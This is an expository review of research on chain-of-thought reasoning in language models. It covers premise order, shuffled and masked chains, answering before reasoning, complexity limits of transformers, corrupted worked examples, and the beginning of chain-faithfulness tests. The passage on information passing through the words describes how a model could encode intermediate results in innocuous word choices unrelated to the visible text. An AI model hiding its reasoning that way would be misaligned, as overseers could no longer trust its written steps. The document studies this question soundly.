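Distractors mixed in with the useful rules lowered accuracy in every order. With ten distractors, GPT-4-turbo proved 57.5% of the 12-rule problems when the rules were in proof order and 40.0% on average across the three shuffled orders. For PaLM 2-L, the figures were 36.5% and 18.2%. GPT-4-turbo's gap between proof order and the shuffled average was about 16 percentage points with no distractors, 23 with five and 17.5 with ten, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that distractors magnify the effect of order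 is only partly true when the effect is measured in percentage points.

They compare their results with psychological studies in which order mattered little for people solving modus ponens problems. But the study they cite for this varied whether a rule came before or after a fact, so it doesn't show that people could easily work through a dozen shuffled rules about nonsense words.

### Reordered math problems

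Chen and colleagues also reordered 220 problems from GSM8K, leaving the final question in place and checking by hand that the answer hadn't changed. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, ending up with 240. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last but still says he lost them on the way home. All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. In the answer shown in the paper, the model subtracts 10 at the end and gets 290.

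GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, PaLM 2-L's from 86.4% to 79.5%, Gemini's from 80.5% to 69.1% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. Overlooking the order of events was the most common identifiable error, though GPT-4-turbo had only about 20 failures to classify.

These drops probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary reordering, because the researchers found candidates for rewriting with a program that tried different orders until one made a model fail. They also report that every model failed at least 10% of the reordered problems whose originals it had solved. That comparison can only show losses, because it excludes problems a model solved only after reordering. The logic experiment has neither weakness, since a program generated the orders without regard to how the models did.

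### Premise order in later models

Most of the models in the 2024 study wrote fairly short chains. A model that reasons at length can restate the premises in a better order before using them, so it should be less sensitive to their original order. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it is, but most of that evidence comes from other kinds of problems.

For *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. They shuffled the clues in two categories and gave the puzzles to QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Its accuracy fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating arrangements. This is only weak evidence that clue order still affects the accuracy of reasoning models. The family puzzles make up about 8% of the collection, so a drop of 6.7 points is about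 ten puzzles. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same puzzles raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which suggests that scores can shift by a few points by chance. The model's reasoning was also limited to 8,192 tokens, and some of its failures may come from running out.

Es-sebbani and colleagues provide stronger evidence from their lists of "A or B" statements. They gave four reasoning models, including Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B, each list both in the order their program generated it and in a random order. Order had a statistically significant effect in all four families of problems. Shuffling lowered accuracy in a family where some variables can take only one value, but raised it in another where pairs of statements force two variables to be equal or opposite.

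They suggest that keeping related statements together led models to commit too early to a wrong pattern. That explanation needs a direct test, because when they read the chains, they found that models had correctly identified the equal and opposite pairs in the original order. In a third family, a single statement linked two otherwise separate groups of variables, and moving it up or down the list made no significant difference. The models often restated the problem as an unordered set of conditions before trying to solve it.

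A result from October 2026 looks like the end of the premise-order effect, but it answers a narrower question. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. The lines had from 4 to 1,024 people. Reshuffling the statements moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points, compared with sending the same prompt again:

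| Front/behind problems | GPT-4.1 accuracy (%) | GPT-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt sent again | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Statements reshuffled | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| All statements reworded, order unchanged | 84.1 | 82.4 |

This experiment compared two random orders, so it doesn't test whether proof order helps. The models also answered yes or no without writing any steps, and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting. A single statement about either end of the line can settle the answer without a chain of inferences, since, for example, nobody stands in front of the first person. Within those limits, one random order worked about as well as another on average. Individual answers changed somewhat more often when the statements were reshuffled than when the same prompt was repeated. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on 96.4% of questions when the prompt was repeated, and on 92.6% when the statements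 were reshuffled. Rewording "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" hurt performance far more than changing the order.

Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort, comparing each problem with a version that was both reshuffled and partly reworded. Without reasoning, its accuracy was 77.1% on the originals and 82.6% on the altered versions. At high effort it was 99.9% and 99.4%, but the altered versions used more reasoning tokens on average (3,455 against 2,052). A change of presentation can therefore make a model reason for longer even when it has little effect on accuracy. On problems involving 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the altered versions. The rewording followed a different pattern at that size, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

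In an earlier version of their test, the prompt listed everyone's name before the statements and accidentally put the names in the order of the line. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% once the researchers shuffled the names, so it had used the order as a hint without any training on the task. Results with proof order call for similar caution, because that order also contains information that a solver would otherwise have to work out.

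### Order inside the model

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that among 16 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, those that handled reordered problems better tended to have internal representations that varied more with the order. The problems gave mappings such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for G(F(3)). Each of the 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders.

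For every prompt, Tao averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, before it began to answer. She then calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for order:

SNR = (variation between the average activations for different orders) / (variation among problems shown in the same order).

A high ratio means that the activations depend strongly on the order of the rules, compared with how much they depend on the particular numbers. Models with higher ratios tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.73 in two sets of two-step problems and 0.62 in a set of three-step problems. The three-step correlation was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for model size.

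The "order-invariant answers" in the title are the correct answers, which don't depend on order. Accuracy here is an average over all 50 orders, so a model could score well and still do much better in some orders than in others. Keeping track of where each rule appears may help a model find the one it needs, but a correlation across models can't establish that. The ratio may also reflect differences in position that aren't used in solving the problem.

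Premise order can still affect reasoning models, and on some structured problems a shuffled list is easier. The losses of 20 or 30 points in the 2024 results came from older models writing short chains, and longer reasoning probably removes much of that loss on problems of the same size. None of the later studies repeated the main comparison, between proof order and shuffled order on long proofs, with a current flagship model reasoning at length.

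### Shuffling the lines of a finished chain

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the premise-order study) leaves the question unchanged and rearranges the chain after the model has written it. Three reasoning models first solved the problems normally. The researchers then altered each chain, gave it back to the model that wrote it, and added an opening such as "Thus, the answer is" for the model to complete.

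Without that opening, a model given a damaged chain may solve the problem from scratch. When the researchers removed the chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 still got 46.3% of the AIME 2025 competition problems right if allowed to write freely, but none with the opening in place.

The table compares four conditions. CodeElo contains competitive programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

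| Accuracy (%) | Original chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2025** | | | | |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** | | | | |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 47.0 |
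| **CodeElo** | | | | |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 points on AIME and for two of the three models on GPQA, where the third, OLMo, lost 2.5 points. On CodeElo, OLMo lost 9.6 points, GPT-OSS 6.9 and DeepSeek 2.5. Each CodeElo score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so DeepSeek's loss could be chance, but OLMo's is too large for that. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which extends the abstract's figure of less than 0.5 points to all the models and all three domains.

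The difference between math and code probably comes from the form of the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which the model can copy from whichever line contains it. A CodeElo answer is a program, and if the chain contains a draft of it, shuffling the lines puts the draft out of order. When all the words were shuffled, OLMo scored 0.3% on CodeElo, lower than with no chain.

On AIME, OLMo and DeepSeek did just as well when all the words in the chain of thought were randomly shuffled. No person could follow a proof in that state, so it is unclear whether the models were following the reasoning when the words were in order.

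### Hiding the answer

The chains usually state the answer, often several times. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70. The model's chain states the answer 70 seven times, so a model that receives the steps of this chain in any order can find the answer without using the reasoning.

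In experiments with GPT-OSS on AIME, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with a block symbol. They also tried masking all letters, leaving only numbers and symbols, and removing the question.

| GPT-OSS on AIME 2025, accuracy (%) | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Answer masked | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 | 90.6 |
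| Letters and answer masked | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| Letters masked, question removed | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| Letters and answer masked, question removed | 18.8 | 3.6 |

Masking the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model relied on the stated answer in a fair number of cases. It still got 73.3%, which shows it could often reconstruct the answer from the rest of the chain. This may not take much reasoning. In the example, masking 70 leaves "21 + 49 =" and a blank, so the model only has to add two numbers.

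The right-hand column also weakens the claim that order carries almost no information. Shuffling lowered the score by 2 points when only the answer was masked, by 16 points when the letters were masked too, and by 39 points when the letters were masked and the question was removed. A reader can tell what a line is for from a sentence such as "so b + 7 divides 56", wherever the line stands. Without such sentences, the model depends more on the order of the lines. Words and order appear to supply some of the same information, so removing one does fairly little harm unless the other is also missing.

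The model wasn't simply picking the most frequent number either. When the researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, accuracy stayed at 91.3% with the lines in order and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% with the lines shuffled. The false answer was the same in every problem and unrelated to the calculations, so a more plausible one might have lowered accuracy more.

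A version of OLMo without instruction training tolerated shuffled lines equally well on AIME, at 78.7%. The ability to find an answer in disordered text therefore seems to come from general training on text rather than training to reason.

### Learning to write shuffled steps

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that can use steps in any order might not need to write them in order, and could perhaps produce several at once. They leave this as an open engineering question. The experiment gives little reason to expect it to work, because the models wrote every chain in the normal order before the steps were shuffled.

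Training on shuffled chains is a better test of whether order matters when a model writes its reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long chains from a reasoning model, then repeated the training with altered chains. Shuffling or deleting steps substantially reduced the trained model's accuracy, while training on chains that ended in wrong answers lowered it by only about 3 points. The model evidently learned more from how each step led to the next than from whether the final answer was right.

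These findings are compatible because reading a chain and writing one are different tasks. Let the chain z consist of steps z₁, z₂, …, zₘ. When a model reads a finished chain, it draws the answer a to question q from p(a | q, z). Every step is already available, so the model can still find the one it needs if it is on line 40 instead of line 12. When a model writes the chain, it draws each step from p(zᵢ | q, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), so a step can build only on the steps before it.

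In the proof about Max, "Max is a lorpus" is easy to write after "Max is a tumpus" because it is only one hop away. A model trained on shuffled proofs learns to write "Max is a lorpus" first, so it has to make all the earlier hops internally or guess. It can't use the line "Max is a tumpus" because it hasn't written it yet. A reader of the finished proof can put the lines back in order because the reader no longer has to find them.

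High accuracy after the lines of a chain are shuffled shows that their order isn't needed to extract the answer. The order may still have mattered when the model wrote the chain, and the written steps may not reflect how it reached the answer.

### Putting the answer first

The most direct way to remove the benefit of a chain of thought is to have the model answer before writing it. Wei and colleagues used this as a control in 2022, with worked examples that contained the same reasoning as an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt but placed it after the answer. If the examples had helped mainly by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, moving the reasoning would have made little difference.

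| LaMDA 137B, accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Answer, then chain | Chain, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| MAWPS (easier arithmetic) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Last letters of two words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Coin flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |

When the model gave its answer before the steps, it did about as well as when it wrote no steps, except on the last-letter task, where it did worse. The small gain on the sports task is within the variation between runs. These results are expected, because steps written after the answer can't influence it. The steps may still lead to a different answer, or they may justify the one already given.

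Tests on newer models are scarcer. The small study by Raganato and colleagues found that asking for a rationale could help or hurt, depending on whether the rationale came before or after the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, describes a case from a working app that coaches people for job interviews. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

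Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat, when given a ten-line prompt to set out the situation, task, action and result. The app's prompt contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions, including one to "lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

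Jo attributes the failures mainly to answering first, but the results only partly fit that explanation. With the second profile, seven responses mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those recommended driving, as we would expect if the model had committed to walking early. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned it, before or after the answer, so something else in the long prompt must also have interfered. The two prompts also differed in length, role and content. A fair test would use the long prompt twice, change only the instruction about what to put first, and include more than one question.

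The basic effect should nevertheless persist in any model that produces text from left to right and has its reasoning switched off, because the model can't use steps it hasn't written yet. A stronger model will get more questions right without steps, but it will still have this limitation. Unlike the losses from shuffled premises, the effect doesn't depend on how well the model searches a list.

The position of the answer in the reply matters less for reasoning models, because they write a long chain of thought before the reply. Asking for the answer first only changes the order of what the model writes after it has finished reasoning. If a developer turns reasoning off and also asks for the answer first, the model answers directly, and the explanation it writes afterwards plays no part in producing the answer.

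## Theoretical results on why written steps can help

A model may not need written steps on some problems, depending on how much it can work out before it produces its first token. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require, puts limits on what a transformer can do without writing anything. There is also a separate argument, about training data, that written steps could help even within those limits.

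### One pass through the layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. At each position in the text, a layer combines and transforms the previous layer's outputs from that position and earlier ones. The top layer's output at the last position gives the probabilities for the next token. A longer question adds positions and therefore more total computation, but each layer processes all positions in parallel. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

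Writing tokens gets around this limit. The model adds each token it writes to its input, so the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all its layers to compute. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore perform roughly L × T operations in sequence. Within a pass, information only moves up the layers, so a result from the top layer can only get back to the bottom through a written token.

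The coin-flip task from 2022 illustrates the difference. The coin ends heads up if an even number of people flipped it, which makes this a parity problem. A model with a chain can write the coin's state after each person, and each step needs only the previous state and the next person's action. A model without a chain can instead count all the flips at once and check whether the total is even, so parity doesn't require a long sequence of operations if the model can count exactly.

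Now suppose five people repeatedly swap gifts, and the question is who ends up with which gift. A chain can again record who holds each gift after every swap. Nobody has found a fixed-depth shortcut like counting for this problem, although one exists for three or four people.

### What each length of chain makes possible

Theorists group problems into classes by the resources they require as the input length n grows. Six classes matter here:

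- **AC⁰** contains problems that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers. The number of gates can grow as a power of n, and each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- **NC¹** allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. It covers everything a finite automaton can do. An automaton reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.
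- **L** contains problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, which is enough to keep track of a few places in the input.
- **NL** has the same memory limit, but the computer can guess, and it succeeds if some series of guesses works.
- **P** contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰ by showing that parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. They believe, but have not proved, that NC¹, NL and P are larger than TC⁰ and that NL and P are larger than L.

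Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. They credit Feng and colleagues with showing, earlier that year, that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem it probably couldn't solve otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied the same general question under a different assumption about precision. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits in the model's internal calculations grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so that the model can represent positions and counts. Li and colleagues fix the number of digits, which is closer to the 16- or 32-bit numbers that real models use.

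| Written steps | Precision grows with log n | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond TC⁰ | Nothing beyond AC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing beyond L | Nothing beyond AC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | All automaton problems | All automaton problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Everything in P/poly, which includes P |

The first entry in the middle column comes from earlier work, partly by Merrill and Sabharwal. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length.

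A very short chain adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. With a linear number of steps, the model can solve the gift-swapping problem by writing one state per swap. They also note that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer would probably take too much computation to be practical.

Their general result sets bounds on CoT(t(n)), the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps:

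TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. TIME and SPACE refer to the time and memory used by a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Using log n steps adds so little because a computer with the amount of memory on the right-hand side could store the whole chain and recompute everything else. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a Turing machine running in time t(n)² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors, can do anything that t(n) written steps make possible. If t(n) is polynomial, so is that time, which is why the class is exactly P.

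The left-hand side comes from a construction in which each written token records one move of the Turing machine. Before the next move, the transformer has to find the last symbol written at the machine's current place on the tape. It can work out the place by adding up the moves so far, but attention produces averages, so a total of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function φ(x, y), which takes the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and scales it to length 1. Scaling removes the denominators, so

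φ(3/10, 1/10) = φ(3/20, 1/20) = φ(3, 1).

The dot product of φ(q, 1) and φ(k, 1) equals 1 only when q = k, so attention can find the tokens with the matching tape position. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and slightly altered layers, but the upper bounds hold with or without these changes.

Li and colleagues turn a circuit into a chain of thought in which each written token gives the value of one gate. The model computes each value from values it already has, so T steps are enough for a circuit of T gates.

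### Which logic problems need a chain

Rules with one condition, like those about Max, form a network of arrows from class to class. Deciding whether Max is not red means checking whether a path leads from "wumpus" to "not red". Finding such paths in arbitrary networks is among the hardest problems in NL. When rules have several conditions, such as "If kere and wope, then fum", the problem is among the hardest in P. The table assumes that precision grows with log n, and the last column applies when problems can be arbitrarily long.

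| Problem | Number of steps known to be enough | One pass can solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (parity) | None | Yes |
| Swaps among five people | Proportional to n | Only if TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| Rules with one condition | Proportional to n² | Only if TC⁰ = NL |
| Rules with several conditions | Polynomial in n | Only if TC⁰ = P |

These theorems don't show that a five-hop problem needs a chain, because they concern problems that keep growing while the model stays the same size. A single pass can also cover more than one hop at a time. In the four-rule proof that runs from zumpus through wumpus, tumpus and lorpus to "not red", one round of attention can link steps that are two hops apart, connecting zumpus to tumpus and tumpus to "not red". A second round can join those links and cover all four hops. Each further round doubles the distance, so in principle 20 rounds could cover about a million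 hops along a single line of rules. This doesn't establish whether training produces such a procedure.

Parity becomes one of the harder problems when a model's precision is fixed, because the model can't count exactly over long inputs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that a fixed-precision model built only from a form of attention needs a chain whose length grows polynomially with the input to solve parity. This matters for logic because a sentence with a long string of nested "it is not the case that" clauses is also a parity problem, since an even number of negations cancels out.

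The conjectures in the last column still appear to be open, even after AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results up to October 7, lists a proof that random choices add nothing to L, but none of its theory titles refers to a proof that TC⁰ equals or differs from NC¹, NL or P. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes November results that include a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but this proof doesn't settle the conjectures either. The theorems don't rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which has been refuted (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

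If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, the theorems would no longer rule out solving the gift-swapping problem in one pass when precision grows with log n, though they wouldn't show that one pass is enough. Li and colleagues' result for fixed precision would still hold, because it depends only on the proven limits of AC⁰.

### Training small models on serial problems

Li and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on large amounts of artificial data, with and without a chain. The four tasks were modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and computing a circuit's output. Modular addition is in TC⁰, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case, parity. Theorists think the other three require long sequences of operations. On these three, models without a chain either needed a great many layers or failed. Models with a chain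 succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

So training can produce solutions of the kind the theorems describe, at least when the training data includes suitable written steps. A language model trained on ordinary text, or rewarded only for correct answers, gets much less guidance about which steps to write.

### Connecting facts that training text keeps apart

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer an explanation based on the training text rather than the number of layers. That text tends to mention closely related things together and distantly related things apart. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training text links France with Paris and Paris with an oceanic climate, but perhaps few passages link all three.

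A small example shows how much this can matter. Let A, B and C be yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no. B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time, whatever A is. If A is yes, the probability that C is yes is

P(C | A) = P(C | B) P(B | A) + P(C | not B) P(not B | A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose the training text contains A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. A model that predicts C directly from A has no examples of the two together and may simply predict the overall rate of 50%. If it writes a value for B first, it can use the two relationships it has learned, and it will answer yes in 82% of attempts.

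Prystawski and colleagues proved that this kind of gap exists for variables linked in a line. They then trained a language model on samples from more complicated networks, with each sample showing only some of the variables. They compared the true probabilities with the estimates the model made with and without intermediate variables. As controls, they also trained on samples that included all the variables, and on samples whose groupings didn't follow the links in the network. The intermediate steps helped only when the samples grouped variables that directly affected one another.

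The locality account and the complexity results imply different remedies. More data won't help if the model has too few layers, but if it has never seen two facts together, training on text that mentions both could make the chain unnecessary. The locality account fits questions about learned facts better than it fits the Max problem, where the prompt supplies every premise. It might still apply to patterns of inference, since text probably contains many more one-hop deductions than five-hop deductions that skip the intermediate steps, but the experiment did not test that.

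### When information has to pass through the words

The complexity results are one of the better reasons to expect a model's answer to depend on its written steps. If a computation needs more sequential operations than the model's layers can perform, some intermediate results must pass through the written tokens. Changing the tokens that carry them should then disrupt the computation.

When a problem is simple enough to solve in one pass, the model may work out the answer before it writes anything, and the chain may contribute nothing. The model may also use the chain because training never taught it the one-pass method. The problem's complexity class doesn't show which of these happened. It also doesn't rule out a lucky shortcut on a hard problem, such as associating "red" with "no", because the theorems only cover methods that are always right.

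Even when information has to pass through the chain, the theorems don't require the words to carry their ordinary meaning. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the tokens encode the moves of a machine. A model could track a coin by starting each sentence with "so" for heads and "then" for tails, while the sentences discussed something else. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, so a few words in a long chain might hold everything the later steps need. The model can also do further computation in parallel at each position without writing it down.

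The argument is weaker for models that aren't pure transformers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* analyzes models that combine attention with layers that carry a running state from one token to the next. Such a layer can perform a long sequence of operations as it processes the text, without writing out any of the results.

The constructions also use hand-chosen weights, and they show only that a suitable transformer exists. Trained models can perform far worse. In Rameshkumar and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models failed on long searches even though they had tokens left.

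## Corrupting the steps in the prompt or in the model's own chain

If an answer depends on the written steps, damaging the steps should change the answer. Some researchers damage the worked examples in the prompt, which tests what a model learns from them. Others damage the chain the model has written and then ask for the answer, which tests whether the answer depends on that chain. The two tests can give different results for the same model, because a model given nonsensical examples could still write a sound chain and rely on it completely.

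### Worked examples with bad reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, took the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written for math problems and corrupted the steps in different ways. One example asks how many chocolates Leah and her sister have left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The table shows this example in several versions of the prompt, and how InstructGPT did with each version on 800 GSM8K problems.

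| Worked examples | Steps in the Leah example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None; the answer is 39 | 15.4 |
| Sound steps | 32 + 42 = 74 in total; 74 − 35 = 39 left | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39.5 |
| Steps out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left; Leah started with 74 − 35 = 39 | 23.1 |
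| Irrelevant steps | Patricia's hair must be 19 + 31 = 50 inches long; 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0 |

The invalid steps don't justify the answer (the 6 is unexplained), yet they lowered InstructGPT's score by only 9 points. The model didn't imitate them. When it got a problem right, its own steps were almost always sound, and when it got one wrong, it made the same kinds of mistakes as it did with sound examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to reason in training, and that the examples mainly showed it what a response should look like. None of the changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, a Google model that had already been trained on chains for these kinds of tasks.

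Their headline figure, that invalid examples keep 80 to 90% of the performance of sound ones, includes problems the model could solve without any steps. Sound steps added 33 points, and invalid steps added 24, or 73% as much. Only the sound prompt led to a correct answer on 134 problems, and only the invalid prompt did on 62, so the validity of the steps did matter.

Staying on topic mattered more. With irrelevant examples, InstructGPT did worse than with examples that gave only answers, and 15 of the 20 responses the researchers read were off topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. Irrelevance may not explain the whole drop, because changing the numbers also made the example's final answer wrong (21 instead of 39). But when the researchers changed only the words, accuracy still fell to 32.8%.

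Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. One of their invalid examples simplifies "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. On average, invalid examples did almost as well as valid ones and better than examples that gave only answers, though no prompt was best on every task. They also found mistakes in the published prompts for three of the tasks, including a line that gives −61 × −3 as 123. They tested only Codex, an OpenAI model that gained more from chains on these tasks than InstructGPT or PaLM did.

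In both studies, the invalid steps still led to the correct final answer, and the models could already do the tasks to some extent. Bad steps do much more damage in training, where the model has to learn the skill from them. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* tests training on chains with stray steps inserted, in addition to the shuffled and deleted steps described earlier. The resulting model wrote long responses full of reflective phrases, but scored no better than before training, and sometimes worse.

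### How far a worked example carries

If worked examples mainly set the form of a response, they should be poor at teaching a new procedure. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a model rearranges blocks into specified stacks. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to add the blocks in order from the bottom up. The researchers wrote 261 of these problems with 3 to 20 blocks, and used small stacks in the examples. The table lists the prompts from most general to most specific.

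| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples that justify each action, for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples that unstack everything and rebuild, for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

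The unstack-and-rebuild prompt did nearly as well as the most specific prompt with both GPT-4 models, and better with Claude. These figures don't quite support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that only the most specific prompt brings an improvement of this size. Their evidence on length is stronger. Accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew, although the procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for 3.

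Stechly and colleagues saw the same thing when they lengthened older test problems for GPT-4-Turbo. On long last-letter problems, the model tended to produce the right letters in the wrong order or number. On arithmetic, it correctly answered all 118 one-digit operations used in the problems but still failed on long expressions built from them. They take this to rule out an accumulation of small errors, but the model could also make small errors in finding the right pair of brackets or copying the rest of a long expression. The coin-flip task was the exception, and accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached about 31 steps. Incorrect worked examples again did little harm on this task, where GPT-4-Turbo scored 96.8% with them and 98.9% with correct ones.

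These models wrote fairly short chains. For reasoning models, a worked example can be worse than none, as DeepSeek found with R1. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gives two reasons. If an example shares many words with the question, a model may treat the two problems as the same and copy the example's steps or even its conclusion. The model may also fail to apply a useful idea from the example.

### Four tests on the model's own chain

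None of this shows whether a model uses the steps it writes itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested that on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, the model wrote 100 chains, which averaged four sentences. The researchers then altered the chains in four ways:

1. **Truncation.** They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer stops changing early on, the later sentences may only justify a decision the model has already made.
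2. **Inserted mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there.
3. **Paraphrase.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the chain. If the original wording held hidden information, accuracy should fall.
4. **Filler.** They replaced the whole chain with dots, to see whether the model needed only the extra computation.

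In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two percentages and correctly chooses 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model followed the altered step and calculated 6%, even though 24% was still in the question. Its result wasn't among the choices, and it picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

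To score the first two tests, let m(t) be the share of answers that stay the same when the cut or the mistake comes a fraction t of the way through the chain. The area over the curve is

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(t) dt,

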